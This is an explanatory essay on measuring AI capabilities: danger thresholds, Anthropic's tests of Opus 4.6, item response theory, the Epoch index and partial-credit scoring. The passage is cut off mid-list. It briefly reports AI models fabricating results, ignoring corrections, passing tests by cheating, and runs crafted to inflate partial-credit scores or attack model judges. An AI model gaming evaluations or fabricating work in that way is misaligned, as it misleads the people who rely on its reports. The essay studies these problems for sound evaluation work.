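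Anthropic tried to put a number on that guess in its first policy, from 2023, which called for a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power adjusted for better algorithms. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 the company replaced the sixfold rule with informal estimates because it considered the science of evaluations "not currently mature enough" for precise ones. Choosing a sensible margin requires forecasting how fast models will cross it, so the immaturity of the science weakens the case for thresholds, which were appealing partly because they seemed to need less science than a general scale.

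Wide margins are also hard to defend once a model reaches them. In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded its original autonomy threshold, which concerned models that could copy themselves and adapt, because it had decided that such abilities didn't call for stronger safeguards at the level it first chose. It later made a warning harder to trigger in a trial where biologists used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. At first, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would have been an important warning sign. After consulting experts, Anthropic lowered this to 1.8. The groups using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 averaged 5.6 and 6.6 errors, so neither would have triggered the warning under either threshold. Anthropic may well be right that the old thresholds were too cautious. But if a developer can relax a threshold as models approach it, its written policy provides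 less protection than it suggests.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew its tests

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a lower threshold for automated research than it has now, called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic had relied on tests like these to show that its models fell short:

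| Test | Line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100-fold | 190-fold (427-fold with experimental software) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21.0 and 22.0 in two variants |
| Build software that helps a weaker model in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecast a time series, hard variant (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
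| Write a compiler for a new language, complex tests | 90% | 66% |
| Suite of smaller research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |

The model didn't pass every automated test, and Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated "most" of them. One failure would be enough to rule out the capability if every entry-level researcher could pass that test. Anthropic didn't make that argument from the two failures, and it would have been weak. The compiler's complex tests represent about 40 hours of expert work, and many good junior researchers might fail them.

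The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the last five because some of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

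METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 40% and people who put it at one in a thousand would give the same answer. The survey's title and wording also told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, which might have led them to give lower estimates. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but learned that one of the five never directly answered the question.

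The follow-ups greatly lowered the upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes. If the 16 people were a random sample, that bound would be 17% with no "yes" answers, compared with 55% with the original five. Neither figure is the probability that the model had crossed the threshold, since all 16 people could be wrong in the same way.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had largely automated any risky field of science. Anthropic couldn't have used the evidence from public use in February, because it didn't exist until after the release.

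But a wrong answer would have had limited consequences, because AI R&D-4 required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a report for every later, more capable frontier model so that it wouldn't have to depend on subjective judgments about the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 within days of the release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down" and wouldn't reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

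Anthropic stopped using the first suite of tests and rewrote its policy later that month. The new policy replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a much higher one based on doubling the rate of progress. For later models, the company turned to other evidence. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a section of examples where the model fell short of human researchers, such as fabricating something or ignoring a correction. Examples like these can show that a model isn't yet a reliable colleague, but not how far it is from becoming one.

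### When a test can no longer rule anything out

Critics of threshold tests can call this case an abrupt failure. The tasks are close in difficulty, so they are informative for perhaps two or three models and then nearly all become useless at once. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604 on the suite of smaller research projects, just above the threshold, and by the next release the main evidence was a survey. The loss of information was at least visible, because Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that confident rule-outs were getting harder.

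Setting several thresholds at increasing levels of danger, each with its own tests and safeguards, can make such a failure less serious, because the next level's tests still work when a test at one level saturates. A developer can also leave a gap between the scores it treats as safe and those it treats as dangerous. On long virology tasks, Anthropic treats scores below 50% as ruling out the level of ability that calls for its current biology safeguards, and scores above 80% as confirming it. Scores in between lead to more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one such task and 90% on another, so a small error in the first score would change only how much further testing the model needed.

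With conservative defaults, developers go further and act as if a model has crossed the threshold unless they can show it hasn't, so a test that stops working leads to more protection. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Before it had finished testing, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

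The protection delayed training and used substantial computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Some of this was a response to a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so it isn't clear how much of the delay and computing was due to the default alone.

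Conservative defaults are a good answer to the objection as long as the next set of safeguards exists and the developer is willing to adopt it. For Opus 4.6 that meant writing a report, but at the highest capability levels it could mean a long halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy promised a pause if the company couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. The current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The default is therefore least certain to be followed at the levels where a mistake would be worst.

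A default also works only if the policy sets a threshold. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in that field. But Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the saturated tests triggered no automatic response, and the company added safeguards on its own judgment.

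Thresholds give forecasters little more than a few dates on which models crossed them, and even those dates can be uncertain. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic that the company had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later, based on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before that declaration, had stated that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

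Both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about a trend. Passing or failing a fixed task can't show whether progress has doubled in speed. That requires a scale for comparing several generations of models, so Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on the trajectory of its models' capabilities.

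## Estimating one underlying ability from many tests

An evaluator can compare several generations of models even if no single test works for all of them. Exam boards also have to compare students who took different exams in different years. They do this by treating each exam as evidence about an ability that nobody can observe directly. If evaluators treat AI tests the same way, an old test can still be useful after it stops distinguishing between new models, provided that some models took both it and its replacement.

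Estimating one underlying ability from many tests is attractive because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It also takes little new work because it reuses scores that developers and researchers have already published. It needs no human baselines, and nobody has to rerun old models, as METR had to when it changed its task suite.

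### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The usual method is item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its common form, the chance that a model passes a question is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success increases as ability rises above difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model passes 73% of questions one unit below its ability and 95% of those three units below.

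METR's time-horizon curve is the same formula, with $\theta$ as the logarithm of the model's horizon, $b$ as the logarithm of the time the task takes people, and $a$ as $\beta$. METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas standard item response theory infers it from the test results, so a question counts as hard if capable models fail it. Which models count as capable depends in turn on which questions are hard. A computer can solve for both at once if enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

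### Linking an easy test to a hard one

Suppose that every question in two tests has a slope of 1 and that the questions within each test are equally difficult. Model A passes 95% of the easy test and 30% of the hard one. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between ability and difficulty:

$$\theta - b = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Model A's log-odds of success are $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, on the easy test and $\ln(0.30/0.70)$, or −0.85, on the hard test. Its ability is therefore 2.94 units above the easy test's difficulty and 0.85 below the hard test's, so the hard test is about 3.8 units harder.

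Later, Model B takes only the hard test and passes 60% of it. That places it 0.41 units above the hard test and about 1.25 above Model A. Evaluators don't need to give it the easy test, because the formula predicts that it would pass about 98.5%. In this table, the easy test is the zero point of the scale. The "old model" passed 40% of the easy test and was retired before the hard test existed.

| | Position on the scale | Easy test | Hard test |
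|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | −0.41 | 40% | 1.5% (predicted) |
| Model A | 2.94 | 95% | 30% |
| Model B | 4.20 | 98.5% (predicted) | 60% |

The easy test now barely helps distinguish Model A from Model B, but it is still needed to put the old model on the same scale as them. Without it, we couldn't estimate that Model B is 4.6 units above the old model, because the two were never run on the same test.

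The anchor loosens as scores approach the maximum. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/(a\sqrt{nP(1-P)})$. For a test of 100 questions with a slope of 1, this gives:

| Score | Standard error, in units of ability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.46 |
| 99% | 1.01 |

This is close to what graceful degradation requires, because the information fades gradually and publishing the standard error makes the loss visible. In the example, the distance between the two tests is uncertain by about half a unit, mostly because Model A did so well on the easy one. Having more models take both tests would reduce that uncertainty.

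Broken questions are worse, because the standard error doesn't include the error they cause. If 3% of the easy test's questions have wrong answer keys, Model A passed 95 of every 97 valid questions, or about 98%. That puts its ability 3.86 units above the easy test's difficulty instead of 2.94. The hard test's estimated difficulty rises by the same 0.92, and Model B's lead over the old model grows by nearly as much. Model B's lead over Model A stays the same, because it depends only on the hard test. A few bad questions can therefore distort long-run comparisons once models score 95%, even though they hardly matter at 50%.

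### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to published benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the original version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind helped fund. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They treated each benchmark as a single question with one difficulty and one slope, and fitted the curve to models' average scores. The calculation takes seconds and doesn't use release dates or computing power.

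The index now draws on 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch changed its statistical method to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new version produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch reports the average of that range with a 90% interval (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This makes sense because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information.

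A benchmark's slope affects how quickly it stops being informative as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, while WeirdML will stay informative for longer. The first section's two invented suites differ in the same way.

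Ho and colleagues checked whether their single-number index captures much of what benchmarks measure. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores, though they had fitted it to those same scores. As a harder test, they used the index to predict METR's time horizons, fitting a line to about 60% of the models in METR's data and testing it on the rest. There, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, accounted for 75% by itself, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. A few benchmarks did better than the index, but each on at most 13 models.

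Epoch AI has called the index "saturation-proof", which is true for comparisons among models that took suitable tests. For the newest models, it stays true only as long as people keep writing harder tests. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them. A hard new benchmark therefore gives only a rough measure of ability at first, and it becomes more precise as more models pass part of it. Because the method estimates all the values together, those later results can also change the estimates for older models.

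### The assumptions behind an ordinary percentage

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that plain percentages also depend on a model. Averaging test results follows psychology's classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative. An evaluator who treats the average as a measure of capability accepts that theory, usually without saying so.

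Item response theory and a plain average can rank models differently. Suppose a test has 20 equally difficult questions, ten with a slope of 2 and ten with a slope of 0.5. One model passes eight of the steep questions and two of the shallow ones, while another passes two steep and eight shallow. Both score 50%. Item response theory weights each pass by the question's slope, so its best estimate of the first model's ability is 0.45 units above the questions' difficulty, and its estimate for the second is 0.45 below. This weighting is an improvement if the shallow questions have low slopes because they are ambiguous. If they test a separate skill that the evaluator cares about, the plain average is fairer.

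Jo and Wilson's more serious worry is that both theories came from tests of people and assume that mistakes are random. Language models make systematic mistakes that depend on a question's phrasing and formatting, the surrounding conversation and the model's settings. A benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question. If a model could answer 80% of the natural phrasings of a question but always failed the one in the benchmark, ten runs would produce ten failures and no evidence about the other phrasings. To estimate ability, an evaluator has to assume that such effects average out to zero over natural phrasings, because otherwise they can't tell from the data whether a question is difficult or oddly worded.

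Jo and Wilson applied different theories of capability to the same benchmark results, using sensitivity to phrasing as their test case, and found that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. They offer an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers can record and defend their choice of theory, rather than recommending one for every purpose. This weakens the case against indices more than the case for them, since Epoch at least publishes the equation behind its index.

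### When a finite test can support a general claim

Any claim about a model's capability covers questions nobody has asked the model. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out when a finite number of tests can justify such a claim. They define a capability over a whole family of tasks and count how many queries an evaluator needs to estimate that capability without looking inside the model.

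Claims about average performance are manageable. A random sample from one kind of task supports an estimate for that kind, however the model works. To estimate the average for each of $m$ unrelated kinds of task to within $\varepsilon$, an evaluator needs a number of tests that grows in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. Twice as many kinds require twice as many tests, and half the error requires four times as many. If the kinds overlap, one shared pool of questions can serve them all, and it is enough for the number of tests to grow in proportion to

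$$\frac{(1 + V)\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that an estimate misses by more than $\varepsilon$, and $V$ measures how badly the best shared pool represents the kind of task it suits least. $V$ is zero if all the kinds draw on the same questions in the same proportions, and rises to $m - 1$ if they share no questions, which brings back the factor of $m$. With $V$ fixed and $\delta$ at 5%, going from 20 kinds of task to 40 raises the formula's result by only about 12%.

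Claims that a model always follows a rule are much harder to support. There are about $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers. If a model adds all but a million of them correctly, an evaluator who chooses pairs at random will need to test around $10^{14}$ to expect a single error. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some broad classes of model, choosing the queries cleverly doesn't remove this kind of obstacle unless the evaluator knows something that connects the model's behavior on one task to its behavior on others.

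Item response theory assumes such a connection, with success depending smoothly on ability and difficulty. This assumption lets results on a few hundred questions support a statement about success rates on thousands of others. An index value can therefore support "this model would pass about 60% of questions like these", but not "this model never fails at addition". Nor can it rule out a risk when that depends on the model lacking one rare and dangerous skill.

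### Uneven abilities

A single number works best when abilities rise together, and models' abilities only partly do. Ho and colleagues found that their index overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in scores. The first is close to the index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models.

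This matters most for decisions on safeguards, because danger thresholds concern specific abilities. A model with an ordinary index value could still be unusually good at attacking computer networks. One remedy is to build a separate index for each field, as Epoch has done for software engineering and mathematics. Each index then uses fewer benchmarks, so linking the benchmarks is harder.

Another remedy is to estimate the number of abilities from the data. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, extends item response theory to several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Each fit produced two dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Safety here mostly describes how a model tends to behave, so only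 general reasoning is a dimension of capability. This seems to give only limited support for a single index, because six of the benchmarks tested reasoning and the other ten came from a safety suite. A set that included agentic coding or image tasks might well have produced more dimensions.

Ai2 also found that models with stronger general reasoning scored lower in its suite on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help people misuse biology, chemistry or computers. They scored lower because the suite counts refusing or failing to supply that knowledge as the desired response. Someone who went by the test's label and added these scores to an index as an ordinary knowledge test would mark capable models down for their knowledge.

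Evaluators can also decide in advance which abilities each task requires. In cognitive diagnostic models, a family of models that Jo and Wilson describe, experts list the skills each question requires, and a statistical model estimates which of them the test-taker has mastered. For example, "3 + 4 − 1" requires addition and subtraction. A language model with both skills might answer 90% of such questions correctly, allowing for slips, while one that lacks either might get 5% right by guessing. This is useful for forecasting because evaluators can predict results on a new task from its list of skills before any model attempts it. An index can't do this, because it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from results. However, the predictions depend on the accuracy of the experts' lists, and an expert who knows which skills people use may not know which ones a language model uses.

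*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by the AI security company Irregular, connects separate abilities to decisions more directly. It recommends grouping the tests of each ability by difficulty, plotting the success rate at each level and finding the difficulty at which it falls to a chosen rate, such as 10%. Evaluators then compare a model's levels with the combinations of abilities that a particular attack requires. For an autonomous attack on a large corporate network, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself but becomes a serious concern if the model can also exploit software and move between machines. In a single average, strength in one of these skills would offset weakness in the others.

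### Order without distance

Even an index that ranks every model correctly may not show how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) makes this objection to every current measure of AI progress in *General capability*. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that the index's distances come from the assumed shape of the curve, which Epoch shifts and stretches for each benchmark but otherwise keeps the same. Other shapes can fit benchmark scores about as well. Without assuming a common shape, evaluators can determine only the order of the models from the scores.

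In METR's results, how large an improvement looks depends on the scale. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. Measured in hours, that gain was larger than all previous AI progress, which is hard to believe. Measured in doublings, it was only a little over one, compared with about four between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both scales fit the test results equally well, because the curve predicts the same successes and failures on each.

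The objection affects a finding that matters to forecasters, that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models gained 0.35 units a year on their original scale before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Lewis points out that new benchmarks began to concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the same time, so the scale may have started to favour the reasoning models that arrived later that year, which are strong in these areas. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, but Lewis suspects a similar distortion there, since METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. In Ho and colleagues' own simulations, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulated histories that contained none. The speed-up may be real, but these two measures aren't strong independent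 evidence for it.

In partial defense of the index, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor when all questions have the same slope. Model B's lead of 1.25 units over Model A multiplies the odds by 3.5 on both tests, from 3:7 to 3:2 on the hard one and from 19:1 to 66.5:1 on the easy one. Evaluators can check this by giving Model B the easy test. Real benchmarks have different slopes, so the factor varies between them, but Epoch AI converts index values back into expected scores on each benchmark, and those predictions can also be tested. Some decisions depend only on how models rank, such as whether a new model is weaker than one already judged safe, as long as the index covers the dangerous ability.

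Lewis grants that equal slopes would produce a genuine unit, but it would be a unit of success at answering test questions, which could relate to useful ability in almost any way. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalyzed time horizons with item response theory, say the index gives up some interpretability to combine many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tried to restore some of that interpretability by translating their scale into time horizons. In their translation, an increase of one original unit corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long, though they call such translations fairly speculative.

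A direct way to check what the index means is to give its top models ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index values, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

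## Getting more from each test run than pass or fail

An index can only combine the scores that benchmarks publish, and most agent benchmarks record only whether a run passed. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks an agent to speed up a slow database query. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) point out in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the test times the agent's query, compares the time with a limit and then discards the measurement. They reran 13 tasks of this kind and kept the measurements. On one, every run by three leading models passed, but Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two only 1.3 times.

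Pass-or-fail scoring also hides differences between failed runs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that the first version of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, gave the same score to an agent that had made no progress and to one that did most of the work but missed a final check.

The best argument for finer scoring is that evaluators can often do it with runs they already have, without new tasks or human baselines. They need the extra information most when pass rates are close to 0% or 100%.

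### Partial credit and milestones

Suppose a task has five milestones, intermediate steps that evaluators can score separately, and a model passes each one 40% of the time when it gets there. The model would complete the whole task $0.4^5$, or about 1%, of the time. In 100 full runs, an evaluator would expect about one success and have a 36% chance of seeing none.

The 40% rates are much easier to measure. If evaluators can start the agent at any milestone, they can try each one 33 times for about the same amount of work as the full runs. Multiplying the five measured rates then gives an estimate with a standard error of about half its value, whereas the estimate from the full runs has a standard error as large as its value. Milestone rates also show progress sooner. If the next model passes each milestone 60% of the time, it will still complete the task only 8% of the time, but the rise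 from 40% to 60% at each milestone is easy to detect.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea in their 2024 tests for dangerous capabilities. They used a human-written solution to start the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then combined the success rates into an estimate for the whole task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains the method.

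For tasks that were too hard even in parts, the DeepMind team had an expert help. At each step the model produced several possible continuations, and the team sorted them by how probable the model itself considered them. The expert then chose the first one that would make progress. If the expert chose continuation number $i_j$ at step $j$, the estimated chance that the model would succeed alone was

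$$P \approx \prod_{j} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j + 1)}$$

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. The milestone estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks when a run counted as a success only if the agent got every milestone right in the prescribed order. When any run with the right final answer counted as a success, the estimates were consistently too low because agents had found other routes to the answer, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for seven tasks. The researchers chose the tasks for their natural sequence, so the bias is probably worse for work such as debugging, where several problems could sensibly be tackled first.

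The expert method did worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and barely correlated with the true rates. This is partly because the formula halves the estimate even at steps where the expert accepts the model's first choice. A model that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of one in 1,024.

Both errors make a model look less capable than it is, so readers can treat the estimates as rough minimums. But ruling out a capability requires a maximum.

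What evaluators can conclude from failures at every milestone also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. In the DeepMind tests, two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones in one task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what evaluators could conclude from such a record with 97.5% confidence, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only ten attempts. An intruder in a computer network usually keeps the passwords already stolen, so the smaller number may be closer to the truth for cyberattacks. Both numbers assume that there is only one route and that the agent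 does no better from the positions it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones.

Newer evaluations tend to report progress directly instead of converting it into a probability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends tests that capture gradual improvement, such as tests with milestones. *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints per task and checks them all against the computer's final state, in no fixed order, so an agent can complete the task in its own way. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), plots the average number of steps that models complete, at each level of spending, in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It also reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in six of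 ten. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the step counts are a useful addition.

Step counts are even more useful when complete successes are rare. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave 17 models tasks that took an average of 89 minutes and cost an average of $10.80 per run. A run passed if it earned at least 95% of the available credit. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the time, and the average across models was 6.4%. Many failed runs had made partial progress before time ran out, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

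Checking the final state still relies on the designer's assumptions about what a good result looks like. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of research-scale computational biology, grades an agent's output against the results of published studies. An agent could get a low score for using a different but valid method, so each task has to prescribe the method. The benchmark therefore can't test whether an agent knows which analysis to do, which is a large part of research.

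Partial credit can also reward steps that don't contribute to the final result. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) built pairs of runs that ended with the same parts of a task complete, but in one run of each pair the agent might have completed extra steps and then undone them. A scorer that gave credit for the furthest point ever reached scored the manipulated runs 0.25 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also missed all 14 cases in which an agent reversed real progress. Two language models acting as judges scored the same manipulated runs only about 0.02 higher, but this rose to 0.05 and 0.07 when attackers targeted them directly. One judge missed two of the reversals and the other missed four. Scoring the final state, as *OSWorld 2.0* does, avoids the problem.

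For dangerous capabilities, however, the furthest point the agent reached may be the better measure, because an agent that gained control of a server and then lost it has still shown that it can gain control.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Partial credit is also central to a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that larger language models had and smaller ones seemed to lack. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from how answers were scored. If an answer counts only when every part is right, the score can jump while the underlying accuracy improves gradually.

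Take a task with 30 steps that must all be right, and assume that the steps are independent and equally hard:

| Accuracy per step | All 30 steps right | Average steps before the first error | All 30 right, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 29% |
| 90% | 4% | 8.6 | 74% |
| 95% | 21% | 14.9 | 93% |
| 99% | 74% | 25.8 | 99.7% |

The average number of steps completed doubles between the first two rows, although the pass rate stays close to zero at 80% and 90% before rising suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had a strong case for using finer scores in forecasting. But the jump in complete successes is real for anyone who needs the whole task done. A network attack that stops one step short may do no damage, and an attacker with a model from the last row succeeds 17 times as often as one with a model from the second.

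Later work made the argument more relevant to agents but also complicated it. Højmark and colleagues pointed out that agents work through long sequences of steps in which one mistake can ruin everything that follows, so a small drop in the error rate can greatly improve the result. The analysis by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues adds that the consequences of a failure matter as much as its frequency. In the table, the success rate of a model with 90% accuracy per step rises from 4% to 74% if the model can detect each mistake and retry once. Its first-attempt accuracy stays the same, so an evaluator who tracked only that number would not anticipate the improvement.

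Some jumps remain even on a smoother scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), from LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutes, used item response theory to estimate the abilities of models released since 2023. The highest mathematics ability in its sample rose 0.5 units between 2023 and early 2024, another 0.7 by late 2024, and another 1.5 by early 2025, when the sample first included reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The study still marked each answer right or wrong, so errors that compound within a long solution may explain part of the last jump. But reasoning models were also a real change in how AI systems work, and finer scores on earlier models wouldn't necessarily have predicted it.

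### Credit above the pass mark

When models pass nearly everything, the usual remedy is a harder test. Dong and colleagues tried a simple version of this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with continuous scores, by rescoring the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant. The official score divides the ten best models into three groups that differ by more than chance. Under pass-or-fail scoring, all ten were indistinguishable, although nearly half of all runs passed.

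They then raised the pass mark to the level of the contest winner. This separated the newest models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. A higher pass mark shifts the range in which the test is informative without widening it. With continuous credit, the newest models still fell into three groups, and none of the older models scored zero on every task.

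Dong and colleagues recommend a score that is zero for an invalid result and otherwise

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ln(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\ln(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

$J$ is the quantity that matters, such as a program's speed, $J_{\text{base}}$ is its starting level, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the level an expert achieved. If the expert made a program four times as fast, an agent that doubles its speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 1.5. The cap at 3 stops a single task from dominating the average. Because the two reference levels stay fixed, results from different versions of a benchmark can share one scale.

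This works only for tasks with something to measure beyond the pass mark. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 compare a quantity with a limit. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks among 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from a revised OSWorld and 20 from a customer-service benchmark. Once a bug is fixed, there is usually nothing more to measure. In METR's data, only 3.7% of runs beat the reference, so extra credit for beating it would make little difference there.

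Even where finer scoring applies, the gain can be modest. In the rerun of 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, pass rates distinguished three of the six pairs of models, and the finer score distinguished four, though the evidence for the fourth was borderline. Two runs that had passed by cheating also stood out in the measurements, but not in the pass rate.

AISI keeps its cybersecurity scores below the maximum in another way, by limiting each agent to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit has delayed this problem only briefly, since Mythos Preview solves all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even with it.

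### Estimating ability from correct answers

On many tasks, evaluators can't rank passing runs by score, but they can still compare the transcripts. Two models may solve the same problem, but one may reach the answer more directly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder questions.

The researchers simulated saturation with past data. They grouped models by half-year of release and treated each half-year's models as references for the next. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The prediction methods were given only correct transcripts from these questions, up to 100 in each field. The researchers used the remaining questions, which at least one of the three had failed, only to measure each new model's ability and check the predictions against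 it. The main test covered 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The study compared four methods:

- Transcript features, such as length, the number of tool calls and the frequency of hedging words.
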